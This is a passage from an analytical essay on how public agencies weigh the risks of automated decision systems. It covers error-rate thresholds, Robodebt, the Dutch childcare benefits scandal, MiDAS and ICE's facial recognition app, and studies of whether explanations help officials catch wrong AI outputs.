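This is positive when e is below B/(B + L), which is 10/100, or 10 percent. The company should deploy the system if its error rate is lower than that.

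Now suppose an official at a public agency considers the same system but gets credit for only a tenth of the gain while bearing the full loss. B falls to 1 and L stays at 90, so the highest acceptable error rate drops to 1/(1 + 90), or about 1.1 percent. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, the company gains an average of 5 per decision, while the official loses about 3.6. It is therefore rational for the company to use the system and for the official to reject it, even though it is equally accurate for both.

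The official also needs much more testing to be confident that the system is good enough. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, the company needs about 30 tests without a failure to show that the rate is below 10 percent, while the official needs about 273 to show that it is below 1.1 percent.

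A good system can easily fail the official's test. Suppose its true error rate is 0.5 percent, which is low enough for both of them. It has an 86 percent chance of getting through 30 tests without a mistake, but only about a 25 percent chance of getting through 273. If it makes one mistake, the official needs about 430 tests in total to reach the same confidence. An agency might therefore spend months testing a system that a company would approve in a week, even if both end up using it.

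### What an explanation adds to a count

The rule of three works only if testers draw cases at random from the population the system will serve. Even then, it limits only the average error rate and doesn't show who suffers the errors. Suppose one in 200 housing claimants is a seasonal worker, and the system gets every seasonal worker's claim wrong and everyone else's right. Its overall error rate is 0.5 percent, well within the official's limit. A random sample of 273 claimants has about a 25 percent chance of including no seasonal workers. An agency with 400,000 claimants could therefore approve the system after a test with no errors and then decide 2,000 claims incorrectly.

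A faithful explanation of how the system works could reveal this problem without further tests. If the official learns that the system divides a claimant's yearly income evenly over the year, they can predict that it will misjudge people who earn most of their money in summer. They can then exclude those claims or test 100 of them. Explanations are most useful for predicting errors in rare cases and in conditions that the test data don't cover.

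Explanations can also reduce the loss from each error. If a letter tells a tenant exactly which income figure the agency thinks is wrong, the tenant may be able to correct it before losing any money. Suppose this reduces the loss from 90 to 20:

| Who decides | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 90 | 10% | 30 |
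| Official | 1 | 90 | 1.1% | 273 |
| Official, if claimants can correct errors early | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 63 |

The official in the last row can accept a system that is wrong four times as often, even though the explanation doesn't make the system more accurate. The agency has to wait for the tenant's reply before it stops the payment. The explanation also has to give the system's actual reasons, or the tenant will spend that time correcting the wrong thing.

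There is no accepted way to determine how many tests an explanation of a model's reasoning is equivalent to, so officials have to judge how much weight to give it. An official who mainly fears blame may give it less, because a table of test results is easier to defend at a hearing than a judgment that the model's reasoning seemed sound.

### Whether public organisations are really more cautious

In *Risk culture in public and private organizations*, Bozeman and Kingsley (1998) found little difference between the two sectors, although a gap would be expected if incentives make agencies more cautious. They asked managers whether their colleagues and superiors took risks and encouraged others to do so. Risk culture varied considerably between organisations, but it had little to do with whether they were public or private.

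Other features of an organisation mattered more. Managers reported less risk-taking where there was more red tape, where promotion depended little on performance, and where elected officials were heavily involved. They reported more risk-taking where top managers trusted employees and the mission was clear. This partly supports the theory, because weak rewards and political involvement are among the causes it proposes. But it also suggests that a public agency with a clear mission and little political involvement may take more risks than a company with a lot of red tape.

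Studies of individuals more often find a difference. *Public Sector Employees* (Buurman, Dur and van den Bossche, 2012) reports on a large Dutch survey that let participants choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity as their reward. Public employees were significantly less likely to choose the lottery ticket. *Risk aversion and public sector employment* (Chang) tracks the savings of 6,276 South Korean employees from 2000 to 2017. Those who started their careers in the public sector held about 68 percent of their wealth in safer assets, compared with about 63 percent for those who started in the private sector.

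The gap in Chang's data was there when people began work and did not change with experience, which suggests that cautious people choose public jobs. Pfeifer found the same in Germany. *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization* (Lee, Wang and Tai, 2026) used German data from 2008 to 2018 and found that working in the public sector barely changed people's attitudes to risk, though there were signs that long-serving public employees slowly became slightly more cautious.

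These findings are weak evidence of how officials treat AI. Chang's study counted property as the "safer" asset and grouped bank deposits with shares as financial assets, so a renter with a savings account would appear to be a risk-taker. Public employees did also hold less in shares, but people who are careful with their own savings may not be equally careful with a programme's budget or someone else's rent support.

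Chang also cites an experiment in which public managers were not consistently more cautious than private ones. The researchers told 150 public and 150 private managers about a disease that would kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two responses. With one, 400 people would certainly die. The other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that everyone would. About 77 percent of the public managers took the gamble, compared with 64 percent of the private managers. The difference was marginally significant, and it disappeared when the researchers described the same options in terms of lives saved.

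The research supports a modest difference in risk tolerance between people who work in the two sectors, but not a rule that public organisations avoid risk. None of these studies measured the error rate that officials or managers would accept from an AI system. The official's 1.1 percent limit follows from an assumption about credit and blame that nobody appears to have tested.

### Robodebt

Three government systems are often cited as reasons for agencies to be careful with automation. All three wrongly accused many people of owing money, and two relied on very simple arithmetic.

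From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments it thought it had overpaid. The payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office recorded their income for the whole year. When the two records disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight.

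Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses their job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Their yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system then counts A$1,000 of earnings in each of the 13 fortnights when they reported no income. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, it calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or a total debt of A$5,200, even though the person owes nothing.

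Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but they had also checked with employers. Automation removed most of this work and let the government increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

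Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averages. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the department did not appeal, so they never led to a public decision by a higher court. The scheme continued for more than two years after the first ruling. This is also blame avoidance, but it delayed the government in stopping a failing system rather than in starting one.

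### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration's model for childcare benefit applications used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch data protection authority ruled this discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of nationality data.

The model helped officials decide whom to investigate, but the size of the debts came from the tax authorities' strict reading of the law. Under that reading, a family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a small mistake. A family that received €10,000 but could not prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

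By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. A faithful explanation of a parent's risk score might have exposed the use of nationality much sooner. It would not have changed the repayment rule, which officials and judges could already read.

Voters reacted more mildly than one might expect from the theory of blame avoidance. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister's party won the election two months later. The same four parties then formed the next government under the same prime minister.

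### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which cost about $47 million. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period even if they had worked for only part of it.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, or gave an answer the system treated as an admission, it could find them guilty of fraud without any human involvement. They then had to repay the money with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. The state could take what they owed from their wages and tax refunds.

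The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its work. It found that 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had seized.

A serious check of a few completed cases would have revealed this. If 85 percent of findings are wrong, the chance that five picked at random are all correct is less than one in 10,000. An official who insisted on 273 clean tests, or a company that insisted on 30, would have stopped the system almost immediately. The agency must have relied on MiDAS on grounds other than testing.

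### When the institution is opaque

A system can be hard to understand for technical or institutional reasons. Technical opacity means people can't follow how the model turns inputs into outputs, even if they have everything the developers have. Institutional opacity means an organisation does not record, share or properly examine what its system does, even if the calculation is simple. The state's refusal to disclose its risk model in the SyRI case is an example of this.

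Robodebt's calculation was almost entirely transparent, since checking it only required dividing yearly income by 26. People still could not easily challenge it because the early letters did not make clear how the department would use their yearly income, and many no longer had payslips from years before. Most recipients also had no way of knowing that the tribunal had rejected similar debts. In Michigan, the agency did not give people an understandable explanation of why it accused them of fraud, but its staff could have checked the system's findings against the original wage records.

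The Dutch case combined the two. The model was partly self-learning, but nothing technical stopped officials from telling parents which documents were missing.

Better explanation methods would therefore have done little for Robodebt or MiDAS and would have solved only part of the Dutch problem. Checking a sample of debts by hand, suspending collection during appeals and acting on tribunal rulings would have helped more. However, scandals are not a representative sample of failures, because a simple mistake is easier for a journalist or lawyer to prove, while errors in a technically opaque model may go unnoticed for longer.

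Punishment for Robodebt was uneven. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, but the code does not apply to ministers. This fits Hinterleitner's observation that blame tends to fall on the administration. The findings also came years after the decisions that caused the harm. Officials who change jobs often may reasonably expect to be gone before anyone discovers a problem.

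### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took a large risk with Mobile Fortify, an app its agents use to identify people on the street. An agent photographs someone's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems, which compare them with government records and return possible matches with personal details. The app draws on databases containing more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

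A large database makes false matches more likely. If a stranger's photograph had a one in 100 million chance of falsely matching any one stored image, a search of 1.2 billion images would produce about 12 false matches on average. A system can reduce this number by searching fewer images or setting a stricter threshold, but the agent needs to know how often the remaining matches are wrong.

ICE started using the app in May 2025. The app's entry in the Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* for that year gave no error rate. The department listed the app as deployed and high-impact, but listed its testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, fail-safe and appeal process as still in progress. It added that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, which belong to CBP. CBP may have tested them, but ICE was relying on someone else's evidence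 about a tool its agents used to decide whom to detain.

By February 2026 agents had used ICE's facial recognition app 100,000 times, according to WIRED reporting summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. An error rate of only 1 percent would mean 1,000 wrong identifications. The true rate is unknown, but 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different, incorrect names for one woman during an immigration raid. ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status.

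People cannot refuse a scan. A privacy document obtained by 404 Media shows that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody, and that agents may scan people regardless of citizenship. WIRED also reported that the Department of Homeland Security approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on facial recognition.

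Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee objected in their *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* that ICE had deployed the app while it was still in beta, but the department did not scale back its use. The app was still in use when the federal deadline for safeguards passed in April 2026, FedScoop reported. In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described plans to give the technology to local police. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could eventually receive it.

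The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July 2026, months after the deadline, and filled in most of the missing information about high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a high-impact tool it had used since February 2019 to rate from one to five how likely people were to evade immigration authorities.

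ICE used a face-matching app even though the technology is opaque. Modern systems turn a photograph into a long list of numbers and measure how close it is to other lists, and an agent can't say what any of the numbers mean. Comparing the two photographs by eye provides some check, but it doesn't show how often the app suggests the wrong person or whether it does so more for some groups than others.

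### Who bears the harm

The model that explains the housing official's caution can also explain ICE's boldness if the agency's shares of the gain and loss are different. Suppose an agency gets full credit for each right decision, so B is 10, but bears only a tenth of the loss from each wrong one, so L is 9 instead of 90. The highest error rate it will accept rises from 10 percent to 10/19, or about 53 percent. The other nine-tenths of the loss falls on the people it misjudges, who have no say in the decision.

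To tolerate MiDAS's error rate of 85 percent, the agency would have to bear only about 2 percent of the loss. Its actual share may have been close to that for several years. The state received the repayments and penalties, while claimants lost wages and tax refunds and had to fight the accusations. The agency may also not have known how bad the system was, but an organisation that bears little of the loss from its mistakes has little reason to count them.

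Weaver's theory depends on voters noticing a loss and punishing someone for it. Unemployed people, welfare recipients and migrants are easier for most voters to ignore, and non-citizens usually cannot vote. Some voters may even reward an agency for being tough on these groups. Agencies may therefore be more cautious when errors would affect people with political influence than when they would affect people with few ways to defend themselves. The four cases fit this idea, but testing it would require comparing many programmes.

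Companies do not always bear the full consequences of their errors either. When a tenant-screening firm confuses two people with the same name, the tenant loses a home, but the firm's customer is the landlord. Comparing a careful agency with a bold company assumes that the company suffers from its mistakes. That is more realistic for a retailer with dissatisfied customers than for a business that sells judgments about other people.

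Political leaders can also raise an agency's risk tolerance directly, as they did with immigration enforcement and with the Pentagon's push for speed in 2026. Officials then risk more blame for moving slowly than for making mistakes. A director who won't field a system until it passes 273 tests without a failure may no longer look prudent to those who decide promotions.

Explaining a face match would not change how much of the loss ICE bears. It could help a misidentified person challenge the match, but only if ICE gives them a way to do so. In January 2026, eight months after agents began using the app, ICE still had no appeal process for it, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

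## Whether explanations help officials catch wrong outputs

When an agency cannot be sure that a model is right, it usually has a person check the output before anyone acts on it. How much this helps depends on how many mistakes the person catches. If 700 of every 1,000 flags at the housing agency are wrong and caseworkers catch 680 of them, few honest tenants lose money, but if caseworkers approve almost everything, the review adds delay and hardly any protection. Explanations could help caseworkers see where the model went wrong, but in the best-known experiments they mostly made people more willing to accept advice, including bad advice.

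### What average accuracy hides

Reviewers show appropriate reliance if they accept a model's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. When a caseworker reviews fraud flags, overreliance harms honest tenants and underreliance lets fraud through.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether officials catch wrong outputs. Suppose an AI assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. An official who accepts every answer is no use as a safeguard but scores 95 percent, the same as one who catches all five mistakes but also rejects five correct answers.

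This happened in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an online experiment in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some of those with advice saw it immediately, along with an explanation. The rest had to do one of three things meant to make them think: choose an ingredient themselves before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

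| How people worked | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice and explanation after a step meant to make them think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

People working alone solved about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, while people who saw its explained advice at once solved only 8 percent of them. The extra step more than tripled that share. On average across all meals, people did clearly better with the explained advice than alone, but the extra step hardly changed the average because people who had to think also did slightly worse when the AI was right.

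The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the list left out the food with the most carbohydrate, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have spotted the mistake.

### Explanations make all advice more convincing

Buçinca and colleagues did not test advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage was due to the explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested advice both with and without explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. In the basic version of each task, an AI recommended an answer and displayed its confidence. Other versions added an explanation, which for the reviews usually meant highlighting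 the words that a separate method had identified as most influential.

The AI judged 84 percent of the reviews correctly, close to what people achieved alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 percent without help, 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a person did not do significantly better than automatic ones.

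Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about these, people who saw explanations did about 5 percent better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone could see that the AI's answers to these reviews were wrong, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after watching it fail. They could learn this because they were told after every answer whether they had been right. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback. If a tenant gives up and repays money they never owed, the agency's records may look the same as if the tenant had owed it.

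Earlier studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal and colleagues point out that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people using it. In one study, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 51 percent of the time on their own and about 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that persuades people to accept more advice from such an AI will raise their scores, even if they understand nothing about the AI. But an agency that employs reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes needs them to know when to disagree with it.

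Buçinca and colleagues think people rarely work through each explanation, because doing so takes effort. People form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. If this is right, a more faithful explanation would not help reviewers much unless something also made them read it.

### Models that people can read

Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough for people to follow. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such models help people notice mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed amounts and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model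 used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same prediction.

People who could see the whole two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it.

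To see whether people would correct a serious mistake, the researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's workings corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

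The researchers suspected that people were so busy with the model's numbers that they overlooked the strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants in a note that the apartment was unusual. Among these people, the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared.

Rudin could still be right that agencies should prefer readable models. The researchers who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia project were studying a model before any hospital relied on it, and they had time to read its rules, which a caseworker with a queue of claims does not have. A readable model may therefore be more useful to the people who approve or audit a system than to those who review its outputs one by one. A note that the claimant is a seasonal worker, and that the model often misjudges seasonal workers, might help the housing caseworker more than the model's full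 calculation.

### Making people think first

People seem to catch more mistakes if they form their own view before they see the model's. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they knew they would get any help. Those who then saw the clear model corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. This fits the results for meals, where the extra step reduced overreliance.

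Even with the extra step, people solved fewer of the meals that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. They also found the system more complex than people who saw the advice immediately did. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an agency let its staff choose the design they preferred, they might well choose the one with which they catch the fewest mistakes.

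The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoyed such work got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2 percent of the time without the extra step and 11 percent with it. For the others, the rate went from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a statistically significant change.

The housing agency could easily hide the score from an official who decides an appeal, since that person has to read the whole file anyway. Hiding it is harder when the score determines which files a caseworker opens, because the caseworker knows that the model flagged them. The agency could mix in some claims that the model had not flagged, without saying which they were. Caseworkers could then no longer assume that every file they received was suspicious, but they would spend some of their time on claims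 with a low risk of fraud.

### How civil servants respond to advice

Most participants in the studies so far were members of the public doing short online tasks for a few dollars, whereas civil servants have training and their mistakes have consequences. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and recruited civil servants for the last one. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

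Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to an expert in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904). But participants in the second experiment were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence", and it occurred whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

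The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade, and officials in countries without such a scandal might never have had it.

Explanations could make selective adherence worse. If a caseworker already suspects people who speak poor Dutch, an explanation that names language skills as the main reason for a high score may seem to confirm the suspicion. None of the three experiments tested this, but Rotterdam's model used language skills as an input.

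### Caseworkers with chatbots

Language models give advice in fluent sentences, so an official may get something that reads like an explanation even if no one asked for one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used a chatbot to search for information. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when that answer was wrong.

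*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 worked without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each question, and the researchers varied how many of the suggestions were right.

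| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average, but caseworkers relied on the chatbot too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right. On the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds, which means many caseworkers followed it on questions they would probably have got right without it. On hard questions, the control group scored 22 percent and caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored 65 percent, though they could have scored 100 percent by copying every suggestion.

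Caseworkers thus often couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. They might do better on the job, where they could consult a policy manual, which the researchers asked them not to do. They might also do worse with a client waiting. The experiment did not compare suggestions with and without explanations, so it is unclear whether a link to the relevant rule would have helped. A link would at least let caseworkers check a suggestion without relying on the chatbot.

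The experiment was based on a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that develops software for public services. The chatbot answered 85 percent of the study's questions correctly. Chen, Esposito and colleagues emphasise the gains for newer staff in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own account of the research. Newer staff may also find it hardest to notice a wrong answer. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week trial of the chatbot in Los Angeles.

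*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with officials at Colorado's labour department, where adjudicators decide who qualifies for unemployment benefits. If a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator has to ask one or both of them further questions. The researchers built a language-model tool that suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit or delete. They tested it on real past claims, and the department's quality reviewers assessed the results.

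In the trial, adjudicators who used the tool worked no better or faster than those who handled the same claims without AI. The adjudicators who used it rated it highly, and their questions were substantially better than those in the department's old records. Many agencies would have taken these two results as proof that the tool worked, but the improvement over the old records must have come largely from something else, such as the conditions of the trial. The tool may have made adjudicators' work more consistent, which would be valuable where a claimant's chances depend on who handles the case.

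Magesh and colleagues tested help with a task rather than explanations of a decision, but their result is still a reason to distrust an agency's claim that explanations work when its evidence is that caseworkers like them. A convincing test would need a comparison group that sees the same outputs without explanations, and enough wrong outputs to show whether anyone catches them.

### Allegheny County's child welfare scores

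A software fault in Pennsylvania made such a test partly possible with real decisions. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff can decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

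The county later found that some scores were wrong, largely because database queries had returned zeros instead of real information about families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

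Staff paid attention to the tool. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, but it rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports that the correct scores would have made mandatory. Staff did not always follow the tool, and they followed it less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases it labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it wrongly labelled mandatory.

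Staff resisted wrong labels more than right ones, but they still investigated most families with a wrong label. Having to ask a supervisor may have discouraged them from overruling the tool.

Staff were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. This seems to have been good judgment, because social workers later offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores in this range, compared with 15 percent of the other families they investigated.

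These figures have limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the correct data, but even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. Many of the errors were also small, and they were not randomly assigned, as they would be in an experiment.

The tool gave no explanation for its scores, so explanations cannot have helped staff find the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point instead to other sources of information. Staff had heard the caller's account, and they could open the family records that the tool should have drawn its data from. They had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed. Employees who have always worked with a score may not develop this skill.

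An explanation on the screen, such as "previous reports: 0" for a family with a long history, might have helped staff notice the fault quickly. But De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that staff might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. The housing agency may do better to give caseworkers access to the payslips and tax data, and enough time to read them, than to show them a sentence about the score.

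### Why citizens' trust is a different question

An agency may also explain its decisions so that the public will trust them. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested this with two imaginary cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. The experiments compared explaining a result with letting outsiders inspect the algorithm, for example by publishing its code. Explaining the result did more for trust than allowing inspection, and it also somewhat raised trust in the human official, but the effects were not consistent across the two cases.

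Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, again found that explanations increased trust, but also found that accessibility mattered. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, therefore lists the outcome as mixed. For an agency, giving people reasons is probably more important than publishing its code.

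Research on the police suggests why explanations have this effect. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on systems that give recommendations to the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, included explanations that told people exactly what to do to get the outcome they wanted. Explanations of every kind increased trust. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation contains.

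If so, an agency could raise trust with an explanation that is vague, irrelevant or false, which can do harm when the decision is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the 700 honest tenants clear up the mistake after reading the housing agency's letter. If a more reassuring letter persuades some of them that the computer must be right, and only 40 percent do so, 70 more honest tenants lose their rent support. A survey might still show that trust in the agency had gone up.

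Trust is useful when a decision is right, because a tenant who understands and accepts a correct refusal can look for other help instead of spending months on a hopeless appeal. The agency should therefore measure whether its letters prompt objections from tenants who were wrongly refused rather than from those correctly refused. It could randomly send each tenant one of two versions and compare how many wrong decisions each version helps to correct.

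### Time to review

Reviewers need time to disagree with a model. Accepting a flag may take one click, while rejecting it means finding evidence and perhaps justifying the choice to a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more likely to overrely on automated advice when they are under time pressure or the task is complex.

In some programmes, people could never check more than a tiny share of cases. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, has roughly 500 fraud investigators and processes 4 to 5 million claims a day, or at least 8,000 per investigator, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026). About 250 AI models look for suspicious billing, and the agency reports that its fraud prevention returned $14 for every dollar spent in fiscal year 2024. If each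 investigator checked ten claims a day, together they would see about one in every 1,000. They could reject false alarms among those, but would have little chance of finding fraud that the models had missed.

Staff cuts make review harder to maintain. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" and blamed a lack of staff and contract support. *U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) Staffing Levels* (2025), by the department's inspector general, examined departures in the first half of 2025. The Forest Service lost 5,860 employees, about 16 percent of its workforce, and the Rural Development agency lost 1,745, according to DTN's *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (2025).

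Rojas was talking about IT tools and AI agents, not decisions about benefits. He wants agents to have as few permissions as possible, and would let them run without a person involved only on well-protected networks that the department monitors continuously. This is a reasonable way to limit what software can do to a computer system, but it would not protect a benefits claimant in the same way, because network monitoring can detect an agent opening the wrong database but not misreading a payslip. Other officials disagree with Rojas even on security. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that people should stay in the loop.

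Staff cuts can leave the housing agency without enough time to check every flagged claim properly. Suppose it has 1,000 flagged claims a month and five caseworkers who can each spend 120 hours on them. If a proper check takes half an hour, they have 600 hours for 500 hours of work. If two caseworkers leave, the remaining 360 hours are enough for only 720 claims. About 196 of the other 280 claims come from honest tenants, and these must wait, go through unchecked, or take time away from other claims.

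A good explanation might help here even if it did not make caseworkers better at spotting mistakes. If it directed them to the right document and cut the average check to 20 minutes, three people could review all 1,000 claims with 27 hours to spare. But the agency would have to measure whether checks got faster, since Colorado's adjudicators liked their tool and were no faster with it. If explanations did not save that much time, the agency could raise the threshold for flagging a claim until caseworkers had time for every flagged file, though it would miss some fraud.

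## Explanation methods for risk scores and other predictions

An agency can explain a risk score in three main ways. Feature attribution divides the score among the inputs that contributed to it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. Both are post hoc, which means engineers apply them to a finished model without altering it. The third way is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Caseworkers, claimants and auditors need different things from an explanation, and a method that serves one well can mislead another.

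### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose a simplified version of the housing agency's fraud model uses only two signals: a recent change in the claimant's income, and a mismatch between the address on the claim and the one in tax records. A claim with neither signal scores 10. A claim with only the income change scores 30, one with only the address mismatch scores 20, and one with both scores 70.

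Together the signals raise the score by 60, but it isn't obvious how much of this comes from the income change. It adds 20 points to a clean file and 50 points to a file that already has an address mismatch. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, averages what an input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. For input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

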